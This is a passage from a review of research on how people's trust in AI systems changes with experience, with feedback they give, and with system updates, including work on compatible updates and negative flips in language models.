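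*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used tasks closer to everyday work. In the study, 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with ten trials of each. The AI's answers came from a script with a fixed accuracy for each task, so it did not learn. On each trial, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was right, and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future.

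Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, requires. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Similarly, a programmer might trust an assistant to alter a database because it writes good tests.

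An average of half the required movement could mean that everyone moves halfway, or that some people move fully and others not at all. *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the same data by the same researchers, separates these possibilities by measuring first whether a reported belief changed and then how far it moved. After 67% of trials, the reported belief did not change. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule would require, compared with 49% across all reports. Leaving out the unchanged reports raises the average, so the 95% figure doesn't prove that people update almost perfectly once they decide to update.

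Some participants gave the same number after every trial within a task, and a few never changed their reports in all 30 trials. Those few participants' reports differed from how often the AI had been right in that task by about 30 percentage points on average, at both the start and the end. The other participants started equally far off but ended about 21 points off. Both groups had seen results that differed from their expectations by similar amounts, so the participants who never changed their reports had just as much reason to revise them. Even 21 points is a large error, since a simple tally would have shown how often the AI was right.

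Many participants were unresponsive in one task and responsive in another, so these may not be two fixed types of people. Neither AI literacy nor general trust in automation predicted who would be unresponsive. A surprising result was the strongest predictor of a change. People may also repeat the same number because they changed their minds only slightly, tend to round, or are tired.

Experts with something at stake also learn, but they may act late. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. Developers built the agents before the tournaments by prompting existing models, and the agents did not learn from the players. When a team's two agents disagreed and one was right, players picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% of the time by the later rounds, although the question themes also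 changed between rounds.

Players could also mute an agent to stop it answering by itself. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. But 73% of muting decisions came later than the best moment. That standard is harsh because the researchers identified the best moment with hindsight, but muting a poor agent late did give it more chances to lose points.

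### Weeks of use

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions, so it can't show whether effects last. Longer studies usually allow less control over what people experience.

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams who worked each week with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy. The agent challenged quick agreement in some teams and encouraged quiet members to speak in others. It decided when to join the team's chat, but it did not learn from the students and had no memory of them as individuals. Its designers loosened its restrictions after the first session and changed how it decided when to speak, so the change students experienced was an update, not the agent learning. The main analysis covers four sessions and leaves out one that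 had a technical fault.

Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the study predicted neither how helpful they found it nor how their ratings changed, and Nixon and colleagues found no evidence that earlier impressions carried over independently of the agent's current behaviour. Students could see for themselves how much the agent wrote, but this did not show whether it was right. Jones and colleagues' participants could not see whether the adviser was right unless someone told them. The two findings are therefore compatible, even though the students' ratings seem more responsive than the unchanged beliefs in *The Belief Update Gate*.

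Helpfulness ratings also didn't reflect how teams' views of their own collaboration changed. Students always rated the supportive agent as less helpful, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams using it, which at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, rated it higher by the last session analysed. The agent may have gradually helped people work together, or the teams may have bonded over putting up with it. Teams that found the agent less helpful tended to improve more, which supports the second explanation, but the study had only 17 teams and can't settle which is right.

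Programmers get clearer feedback, because their code either works or doesn't. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students learning to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. In an 80-minute class, the students watched the instructor demonstrate Copilot, including some of its mistakes, and tried a small task. They then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. The study treated Copilot as a single tool and was not designed to detect learning or updates during that time.

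After the class, 49% of students said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% said it had risen further and 37% said it had fallen. Falls became much more common with extended use, but average scores on the trust questionnaire still went up a little. Students' agreement that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's rose significantly during the project.

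The students' explanations suggest that the project taught them more about where Copilot fails. Over a third said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do parts of the work by hand, a theme that had not come up after the class. One student had to find the right file after Copilot repeatedly failed to, even though it had access to the whole program. Of the students whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Both groups may have been responding sensibly to different experiences, but the study did not measure how well Copilot worked for each student, so it can't show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated. It also measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and students may have taken the instructor's use of Copilot in class as an endorsement.

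Trust can also grow while people remain aware of a system's flaws. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals' trust grew this way. Such a rise could be justified if the system is useful despite its errors, but it is more worrying when people can't check the work. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to verify its answers. Rising trust over months may also be a correct response to improvements in the tools.

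### When experience corrects trust

The evidence is strongest for timely knowledge of the right answer, because Experiment 3 varied it at random and kept the rest of the procedure the same. But the knowledge also has to be reasonably complete. Suppose 70% of a coding assistant's suggestions are right, 15% crash at once, and 15% contain bugs that surface weeks later. A programmer who counts everything that runs as a success will see a success rate of 85%, and her trust will settle about 15 points too high, however much experience she gains.

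An update can make the problem worse. If it turns half the crashes into hidden bugs, the assistant is still right 70% of the time, but its apparent success rate rises to 92.5%.

Thoroughly checking a random sample would avoid this bias but give a less precise estimate. If the programmer checks 8 suggestions out of 40, her estimate has a margin of error of roughly 32 percentage points, compared with 14 if she checks them all. Five colleagues who each check eight could get that precision back by pooling their results, as long as they use the same version for similar work.

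People also need to connect individual errors with the system's overall reliability. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants without feedback failed to do this. A running record of the system's performance might help. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed in each subject, and *The Belief Update Gate* proposes testing summaries of performance over time, but neither study tested such a display. If the system changes, the record would also have to show which version produced each result.

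## Does teaching a system make people trust it more?

Many products let users correct an AI system's mistakes, and some companies use the corrections to retrain the system. This seems likely to raise trust, because people generally like to have a say. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites two psychology studies from the 1990s that suggest this. People placed more trust in a team leader or decision procedure that took account of their input, and less in one that asked for their input and then ignored it.

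Research on algorithm aversion seems to support the same expectation. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. But the algorithm did not learn from these changes, so participants could adjust its forecasts but not teach it to make better ones. The study also measured willingness to use the algorithm, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

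### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt and colleagues tested what happens when people believe they are teaching a system. They asked 153 people to review boxes that a face detector had supposedly drawn around faces in photographs. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, so the system did not learn. Participants saw three rounds of 30 images. About half the errors were boxes around things that weren't faces, and the rest were faces without a box.

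One group corrected every error by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told these people that the system would use their corrections to update itself between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. The other group only said whether each output was right, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. In each group, the detector's accuracy over the three rounds rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images, and only the timing of the errors differed.

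People who corrected the detector trusted it less than people who didn't, regardless of how its accuracy changed, and thought it was less accurate. The researchers had expected people to trust it more if it improved after their corrections and less if it didn't. The effects were small. Whether people made corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (a generalised eta squared of 0.049) and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates. Participants noticed when the detector improved, but they did not trust the improving version significantly more than the others.

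The people who made corrections were also the only ones who believed that the system was learning and the only ones who had to wait between rounds. Any of these three differences could have lowered their trust.

### Believing that the system learns

Six years later, the same researchers tried to separate the work of correcting a system from the belief that it was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments. The first used the same fake face detector with 107 people and kept its accuracy at 80%. Some participants corrected the boxes by hand, and others only marked each output as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would update from their answers and the rest that the answers were for quality control.

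Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. However, the belief was not very strong. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, people who had heard that it would update gave an average of 4.71 out of 7, only a little above neutral.

The results for correcting by hand are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Honeycutt and colleagues write there that giving feedback on a task with right answers lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In this experiment, the difference in trust was not significant, and the difference in perceived accuracy just missed the usual threshold. The only significant effect was that people who corrected the system by hand rated how it had changed more negatively, with an eta squared of 0.037. The experiment did not reproduce the 2020 result, but a study of 107 people has roughly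 a one-in-three chance of missing an effect on trust as large as the one found then.

It was also only partly separate from the 2020 experiment, which supplied two of its four groups. One of these groups made corrections and believed the system was learning, and the other did neither. New participants made up the remaining two groups. If the new participants were more trusting than the old ones, the overall comparison between correcting and not correcting would not be distorted, because each side contains one old group and one new group. But the difference could hide or imitate a combined effect, in which correcting lowers trust mainly among people who think the system is learning. The studies of human teams suggest that this combination matters, because people who expect their input to count are the ones who can feel ignored.

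### Feedback that is partly a matter of opinion

The other two experiments used a task in which some of the feedback was a matter of opinion. A classifier labelled short textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced its choice. It was a real model that the researchers had deliberately made flawed, and it was right 80% of the time. It did not learn from the participants.

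The study had three rounds of 15 passages. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the labels and rated how relevant the five words were, and a third did both and also edited the list of words. The researchers told both feedback groups that the system would update between rounds.

| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of correcting or giving feedback on trust | Effect on perceived accuracy | Perceived accuracy over time, when true accuracy was constant |
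|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Faces | Lower (0.049) | Lower (0.035) | – |
| 2026, first | 107 | Faces | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Fell (0.022) |
| 2026, second | 144 | Text | Not significant | Not significant | Rose (0.166) |
| 2026, third | 94 | Text | Not significant | Not significant | Rose (0.045) |

The figures in brackets are effect sizes (generalised eta squared), except for the p-value. In both text experiments, people in every group thought the classifier was improving, including those with no reason to expect it to change. The second experiment showed everyone the passages in the same order, while the third varied the order and found a smaller rise. The order may therefore explain part of the larger rise, though the participants also differed, with crowdworkers in the second experiment and computer science students in the third.

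Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting a system makes people think less of it when there is a right answer, but not when the feedback is a matter of opinion. In their view, redrawing a box feels like cleaning up after a faulty system, while choosing words feels like bringing the system closer to one's own way of thinking.

The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the experiments varied how subjective the feedback was while keeping the task the same. The text task also had half as many errors as the face task, and it came with explanations. Its labels were objective, since every passage came from either a history book or a computer science book. People who corrected labels were therefore fixing plain errors, as people did with the faces, yet they did not trust the classifier significantly less than people who gave no feedback. Effort could explain the difference equally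 well, because changing a label is easier than redrawing a box.

### Why correcting might lower trust

The researchers attribute the 2020 result to the way correcting errors makes them stand out. Someone who quickly approves a correct image and then spends time repairing a wrong one may remember the wrong one better, and later overestimate how often the system failed.

None of the experiments measured what people remembered, so the memory explanation is still a hypothesis. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that, alternatively, people found correcting the system inconvenient. People may think less of a system that makes extra work for them, even if they remember its record perfectly. Both explanations fit the finding that it made no difference whether people believed the system was learning.

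An experiment could test whether trust falls because the detector's failures are more salient than its successes or because correcting them is inconvenient. It would make people work equally hard on the correct images, for example by tracing every box that the detector had already drawn in the right place. If salience is the cause, this should reduce the loss of trust, because the successes would become as memorable as the failures. If inconvenience is the cause, the extra work should lower trust further.

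Experiments with email sorting count against any general rule that giving feedback lowers trust. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's email, and reviewed 20 messages that a classifier had labelled as being about baseball or hockey. The classifier got five of the 20 wrong in the first experiment and two wrong in the second.

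For some participants, the interface explained each label by highlighting the three words that had influenced the classifier most. Participants also differed in the feedback they could give. Some gave none, some confirmed or corrected each label, and some named three words the classifier ought to use. The researchers told participants that once they had finished all 20 emails, the classifier would learn from their feedback. It did not learn during the task, and participants never saw an updated version.

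With the weak classifier, both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Explanations did the opposite, apparently because they showed people how poor the classifier's reasons were. People therefore had the worst experience when they saw an explanation but couldn't respond to it. With the stronger classifier, feedback had no clear effect on trust overall, but people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the system needs it.

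People who named words trusted the weak classifier more than people who gave no feedback, but thought it was less accurate. Their lower estimate of its accuracy is hard to explain by salience, because they had to name words for every email, whether the label was right or wrong, so the extra work did not single out the errors.

The split between trust and perceived accuracy probably reflects a difference in the questions. The trust question was about whether participants would trust the model to sort the boss's email in the future. Of those who had named words, 76% expected the classifier to do better on new emails, compared with 47% of those who had given no feedback. In the face experiments, people rated the performance of the system they had just used. Someone can reasonably think a system is poor now but will be good enough once it has learned from them.

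Such optimism would have been justified for the weak classifier. When the researchers applied the participants' feedback after the study, its accuracy on test emails rose from 76.5% to 86.2% with the suggested words and to 83.6% with the corrected labels. The stronger classifier had less room to improve, and its accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.8% with the suggested words and to 95.1% with the corrected labels. But about half of the people who had given the weak classifier no feedback still expected it, without good reason, to get an email right that it had got wrong before.

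### Watching a system improve

People can also see a system get better without doing any work on it. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing a system improve makes people rely on it more. They asked 452 people to imagine managing a call centre and to forecast the number of calls on a given day, using information such as the day of the week and recent sales. After eight practice rounds, participants made a ninth forecast that partly determined their pay. They made an initial forecast, saw an adviser's, and could then revise their own.

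The adviser was either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", and both gave the same forecasts. Some people saw the adviser's forecasts only in the final round. Others had already seen its forecasts and the correct answers during practice, where the adviser either improved or stayed about the same. The researchers had written all the forecasts in advance, so the improving software did not actually learn.

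The researchers measured reliance as the weight a person gave to the advice:

weight = (revised forecast − initial forecast) / (adviser's forecast − initial forecast)

If someone forecasts 5,000 calls, sees advice of 5,600 and changes her answer to 5,300, the weight is 50%. The average weights were as follows:

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen before, not improving | Seen before, improving |
|---|---|---|---|
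| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

People gave unfamiliar software at least as much weight as an unfamiliar expert, with no significant difference between the two, so they were not averse to software in general. They gave the software much less weight after seeing it err without improving, but did not give the expert less weight after the same errors. However, the difference between the familiar expert and the familiar software was only marginally significant. People relied significantly more on software that improved than on software that stayed the same.

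They did so even though the improving software had made larger errors on average (6.3% compared with 5.5%). Its errors shrank from 12% to 4.5%, while the other software's errors moved up and down before also ending at 4.5%. Someone who weighed all past results equally would have preferred the software that stayed the same, so participants seem to have given more weight to recent results or to the trend.

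This was a sensible response, as a rough calculation shows. In a trial run, people's own forecasts were wrong by 5.5% on average. If a person's errors and the adviser's are independent and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight to give the adviser is approximately

own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

This gives 50% for software with a typical error of 5.5%, and 60% for software whose error has fallen to about 4.5%. Participants gave the steady software 40% and the improving software 64%, so by this standard they relied too little on the first and about the right amount on the second. The comparison is only approximate, because participants may have become better forecasters during practice.

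Berger and colleagues excluded 184 of the 636 people who finished the experiment, for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering unusually quickly or slowly. The system's improvement was also unusually smooth. They point out that real machine learning can involve temporary setbacks, and they did not test how people react to such setbacks.

### Hearing that a system has improved

Few users see a system's errors this clearly. More often, a company tells them that its product has improved. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested the effect of such information in seven preregistered studies. Participants read short descriptions of algorithms and human experts, but did not use an algorithm or watch one learn.

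| Study | People | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Trust in humans and algorithms to judge personality or recommend treatment (0 = human, 100 = algorithm) | 25.5 for personality, 34.1 for treatment |
| 2 | 200 | Trust in a psychologist or an algorithm, each right 80% of the time (1 to 7) | Psychologist 4.99, algorithm 4.62 |
| 3 | 400 | The same, with or without a record that improved to 80% | Algorithm rose from 4.48 to 5.00; psychologist stayed at about 4.97 |
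| 4 | 300 | Choice between a psychologist and an algorithm, with a possible bonus for choosing well | Algorithm chosen by 26.7% with no record, 50.5% with a record of 80%, 66.3% with an improving record |
| 5A | 400 | Trust in sources of dating recommendations (1 to 7) | Psychologist 5.00, "traditional analytical algorithm" 4.47, "machine learning algorithm" 5.05, algorithm with an improving record 4.99 |
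| 5B | 200 | Choice between one's own judgement of an artwork and an algorithm's | "Algorithm" 43.6%, "machine learning algorithm" 66.7% |
| 6 | 800 | Preference for an algorithm to select an artwork (0 = curator, 100 = algorithm) | 41.0 with a steady record, 47.7 with an improving one |

In the first two studies, participants also thought humans were better at learning than algorithms. In Study 2, they rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.48. This difference statistically accounted for part of the gap in trust. Reich and colleagues conclude that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that an algorithm that makes mistakes will keep making them.

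An improving record raised trust, but some of the studies may also have made the improving algorithm look more accurate than the one it was compared with. In Study 3, participants read that the improving algorithm was right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year. The last two figures sound like averages over the whole period. If they are, and if the workload was even, the algorithm was right 80% of the time in months four to six and 90% in the second half of the year. The comparison algorithm was right 80% of the time, with no sign of change. Participants who worked this out had a good reason to trust the improving algorithm more, whatever they believed about its ability to learn. Studies 4 and 5A have the same problem.

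Study 6 avoids this problem by giving a separate figure for each period. Of the artworks the improving algorithm chose, 55% sold two years ago, 60% last year and 65% in the current year. The steady algorithm had a success rate of 65% over two years, so the improving one had no advantage in accuracy. It still gained nearly seven points on the preference scale. This is better evidence that people value improvement itself, although a score of 47.7 means they leaned slightly towards the human curator.

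In Study 5B, the words "machine learning" alone raised the algorithm's share of choices by 23 percentage points. Participants had no evidence that the algorithm had learned anything or judged art well. Such a label can therefore raise trust without making that trust better calibrated.

In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) asked whether improvement also helps an AI system compete with a human for a job. Their 905 participants included 59 in a pilot and 52 in a side experiment about talent and skill. In the three main experiments, people rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a human or an AI candidate. The candidate's record was either steady or started lower and rose to the same level. The candidates were hypothetical, and no participant worked with an AI system that learned.

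In the first experiment, 208 people saw photographs of tattoos from the start of a candidate's career and from the present. In the second, 195 people saw graphs of performance in sales, logistics, law and tattoo design. In a later experiment, 391 people saw both photographs and graphs for tattoo design. Improvement narrowed the human candidates' advantage by 0.34 points in the first experiment, which was not significant, by 0.69 in the second and by 1.18 in the later one. The pooled estimate was 0.79 points.

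The paper's title overstates the result. In the experiment with graphs for four jobs, people preferred humans by about 0.8 points when the human and AI records were both steady, and by only 0.1 when both improved. But in the largest experiment, that preference only fell from about 1.8 points to 0.6, so people still preferred humans to an improving AI system.

A narrower gap between the ratings of humans and AI systems also doesn't necessarily mean that people thought better of the AI system. The published estimates imply that an improving AI system scored about 0.9 points higher than a steady one in the experiment with four jobs. In the first tattoo experiment, it scored about one point lower than a steady one, and the drop was even larger for humans. In the largest experiment, improvement raised the AI system's rating by about 0.4 points and lowered the humans' rating by about 0.75, so most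 of the narrowing came from the humans' lower rating. Milczarski and colleagues suggest that people may value consistency more in tattoo design because tattoos are permanent.

### How the findings fit together

People who watched or read about a system's improvement did no work on it. In Berger and colleagues' experiment, the software improved without their help, whereas the people who redrew boxes had to deal with each error themselves. A system could therefore gain trust by improving but lose some of it if users have to correct its errors.

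However, the 2020 face experiment shows this can't be the whole explanation. Some participants didn't correct the detector but saw its accuracy rise from 70% to 90%. If watching improvement is enough to raise trust, they should have trusted it more than people who saw its accuracy fall, but the experiment found no significant difference.

The studies' different measures may explain this. Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants whether the system performed reliably, and over the whole session it had been right 80% of the time for everyone. Berger and colleagues measured how much people relied on the next forecast, for which the latest results matter most. Their participants also had money at stake and needed help with an uncertain forecast, while Honeycutt's could spot faces in photographs without a detector.

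None of the systems in these experiments learned from participants during use, so the researchers could show everyone in a group the same performance. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that when a system does respond to feedback, people may prefer it because their feedback improved it rather than because they enjoyed giving feedback. They cite one study of a tool for recommending citations, in which people who could adjust its settings found the same recommendations more relevant. Being able to adjust a system may therefore have some benefit even when its output is no better.

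The face and text experiments also required people in the feedback groups to give feedback, whereas most products leave it optional. The amount of work varies too. A programmer who ignores a suggestion from Cursor's Tab gives the company feedback without any extra work, but rewriting a faulty function that Composer produced is much closer to redrawing boxes. Her correction is also one among a great many, so the next version may well make the same mistake.

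In human teams, people lost trust when they gave input and saw it ignored. In the 2020 experiment, however, people who corrected a software detector that failed to improve did not trust it significantly less than people whose detector improved. Only 78 people made corrections, divided among three versions of the detector, and they used it for about 15 minutes. A programmer who has corrected the same mistake for weeks might react differently.

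## What happens to trust when a system is updated?

A new version may fix a mistake that a programmer has been correcting for weeks but introduce errors in work she no longer checks. An update can therefore make a user less successful even when it makes the system more accurate, as an experiment in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed.

A companion paper from the same year, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may act on wrong predictions in cases where the old version would have been right.

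### Compatible updates

In a compatible update, the new version stays right in every case that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues also define a weaker, local form of compatibility, in which the new version only has to stay right where a particular person trusts the system. Full compatibility is hard to achieve, so they measure how close an update comes to it:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

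Suppose the old version of an assistant is right on 80 of 100 cases. A programmer who uses it has learned which 80, so she accepts those answers without checking and does the other 20 cases herself. The new version is right on 90 cases, but 8 of its 10 errors are among the 80 she doesn't check.

| | Cases she accepts (80) | Cases she does herself (20) | All cases (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 80 | 0 | 80 |
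| New version right | 72 | 18 | 90 |

The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. If she keeps her old habits, she now lets eight errors through, up from none. She also does 18 cases by hand that the assistant would get right. The new version is right 90% of the time in both groups, so her mental model no longer helps her decide when to check.

In the 80 cases where she relies on the assistant, she expects no errors and gets eight. Her overall trust would not reveal this problem. If she still thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time, she seems to trust it too little, because it is right 90% of the time.

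In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. At those rates, the programmer would earn $3.20 with the old version and $1.60 with the new one. A newcomer who accepted every answer from the new version would earn $2.00, so the programmer's experience with the old version now puts her at a disadvantage. Once she learned where the new version fails, she could earn $3.60.

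The players were online workers who had to label boxes as defective or not, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so nobody could become good at judging boxes. The only thing players could learn was when Marvin failed, which might be on every blue square. They saw the result of each decision straight away.

Marvin did not learn, because its errors followed a rule that the researchers had set. After 75 of the 150 boxes, they raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible. Marvin might, for example, go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. For others, it began to fail on boxes it had previously got right.

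Players did better after the compatible update than players whose Marvin never changed. After the incompatible update they did worse, although their Marvin was now more accurate. Their performance later stabilised as they learned the new pattern of errors, probably because they saw every result and the new version did not change again. Neither condition holds for a programmer whose assistant changes every few hours and whose bugs surface weeks later.

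### Does ordinary retraining produce compatible updates?

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates with real data on whether convicts reoffended, borrowers defaulted and hospital patients died. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (such as a borrower who defaults) above a random negative one. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

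| Data | Type of model | AUC, old version | AUC, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Deaths in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Deaths in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

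Every update improved the ranking, but even the most compatible one got about a quarter of the old version's correct cases wrong. A model can rank cases better, and so have a higher AUC, while classifying fewer of them correctly. Some of the cases lost at the compatibility score of 0.40 may therefore reflect a fall in accuracy. If the old model was right on a share *a* of all cases, a new one with that score can be right on at most 0.4*a* + (1 − *a*), which is less than *a* whenever *a* is above 62.5%. The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is also drastic, so these scores may not carry over to routine product updates.

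Ordinary training takes no account of the old version. It minimises a loss, which for each case is −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty they call dissonance:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the ordinary loss in cases the old version got right, and zero in all other cases. The developer chooses λ, the weight on dissonance. If λ is 1, the loss doubles in cases the old version got right. For example, if the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 where the old version was wrong and 1.39 where it was right.

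The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities, but this makes it more likely to copy the old model's mistakes. With every penalty they tried, the developer could at first gain compatibility while losing little performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance substantially.

This penalty protects everything the old version got right equally, even in cases that users always check. Protecting only the cases people have stopped checking might reduce accuracy less, but the developer would need to know which cases those are for each user. Bansal and colleagues consider that impractical for a system with many users. In its general guidelines for human-AI interaction, also from 2019, Microsoft advises designers to limit disruptive changes when they update a system and to tell users about them.

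### Negative flips in language models

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a system got right and the new version gets wrong. *MUSCLE*, a 2024 Apple study by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, measured negative flips in language models. It examined a common arrangement in which a developer adapts a general model to a particular task by training a small add-on, called an adapter. When the general model changes, the developer has to train the adapter again.

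The table gives some of their results for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is one minus the compatibility score.

| Update | Test | Old version right | New version right | Negative flips, as a share of all cases | Negative flips, as a share of the old version's right answers |
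|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |

In the first row, gains and losses almost cancelled out. A developer looking only at average accuracy would have seen almost no change, even though about one in seven of the old version's right answers had become wrong. The choice of denominator also matters. On GSM8K, only 11.6% of all cases went from right to wrong, but someone who had learned which problems Vicuna could solve would have found that it now failed on 43% of them.

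Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which both versions are wrong but give different answers. A user may have learned to work around the old error, and that workaround is useless against the new one.

Their remedy is to train the new adapter further. This training pulls the model towards the ordinary new version when it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and towards the old version when it predicts wrongly. In the Llama update, this reduced negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% of all cases and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Some of the reduction came from making fewer errors overall. But negative flips fell by 41% while total errors fell by 24%, so the training seems to have particularly preserved correct answers from the old version.

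The method works less well when the old version is much weaker than the new one. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, and in the update to Phi 1.5, the method reduced negative flips by 2% and lowered accuracy by three percentage points. None of these models learned from users, and the study did not test whether fewer negative flips helped people work with them.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in models that sort items into categories. Adding categories leaves less room between them, so a small shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which is called a negative flip. Protecting the old categories reduces negative flips but can make the model worse at learning the new ones.

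Negative flips also occur in more recent language models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied six families of models that judge whether search results are relevant. One was Google's Gemini Flash, whose rate of negative flips gradually fell over versions 3.5 to 3.8, all released between May and September 2026. In nearly all the families, one standard prompt produced far more negative flips than another. Replacing a different part of a system can also cause negative flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures those that occur when a new search component supplies documents to a language model.

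People would benefit from a warning about which answers an update had probably made wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested possible warning signs in small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among multiple-choice questions the old version had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence distinguished the answers it got wrong from the rest with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. Without an answer key to identify those questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than guessing.

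The old version's confidence did not reliably predict which answers an update would break. In multiple-choice tests, negative flips, where the new version gets wrong what the old one got right, were concentrated among answers in which the old version had low confidence. The connection was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, so a programmer could not rely on checking only the tasks where the old version's confidence had been low.

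Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This repairs some negative flips but loses correct answers that only the new version can produce. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

### Showing people what an update changed

Another approach is to show users the old and new versions side by side and let them judge. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat asked 280 people to correct an agent and then decide whether each update had helped. The agent moved around a simple grid, earning points for collecting blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and every step.

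In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked moves they would have made differently. The system then offered them a new version, chosen from six policies (rules for how to act) that the researchers had trained beforehand. It picked the available policy that agreed best with the person's corrections so far. Participants' feedback therefore affected the agent's behaviour, unlike the corrections to Honeycutt and colleagues' fake face detector, but the system did not train the agent on that feedback.

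The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically. The other three groups watched both versions and chose which to keep. They saw the versions on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

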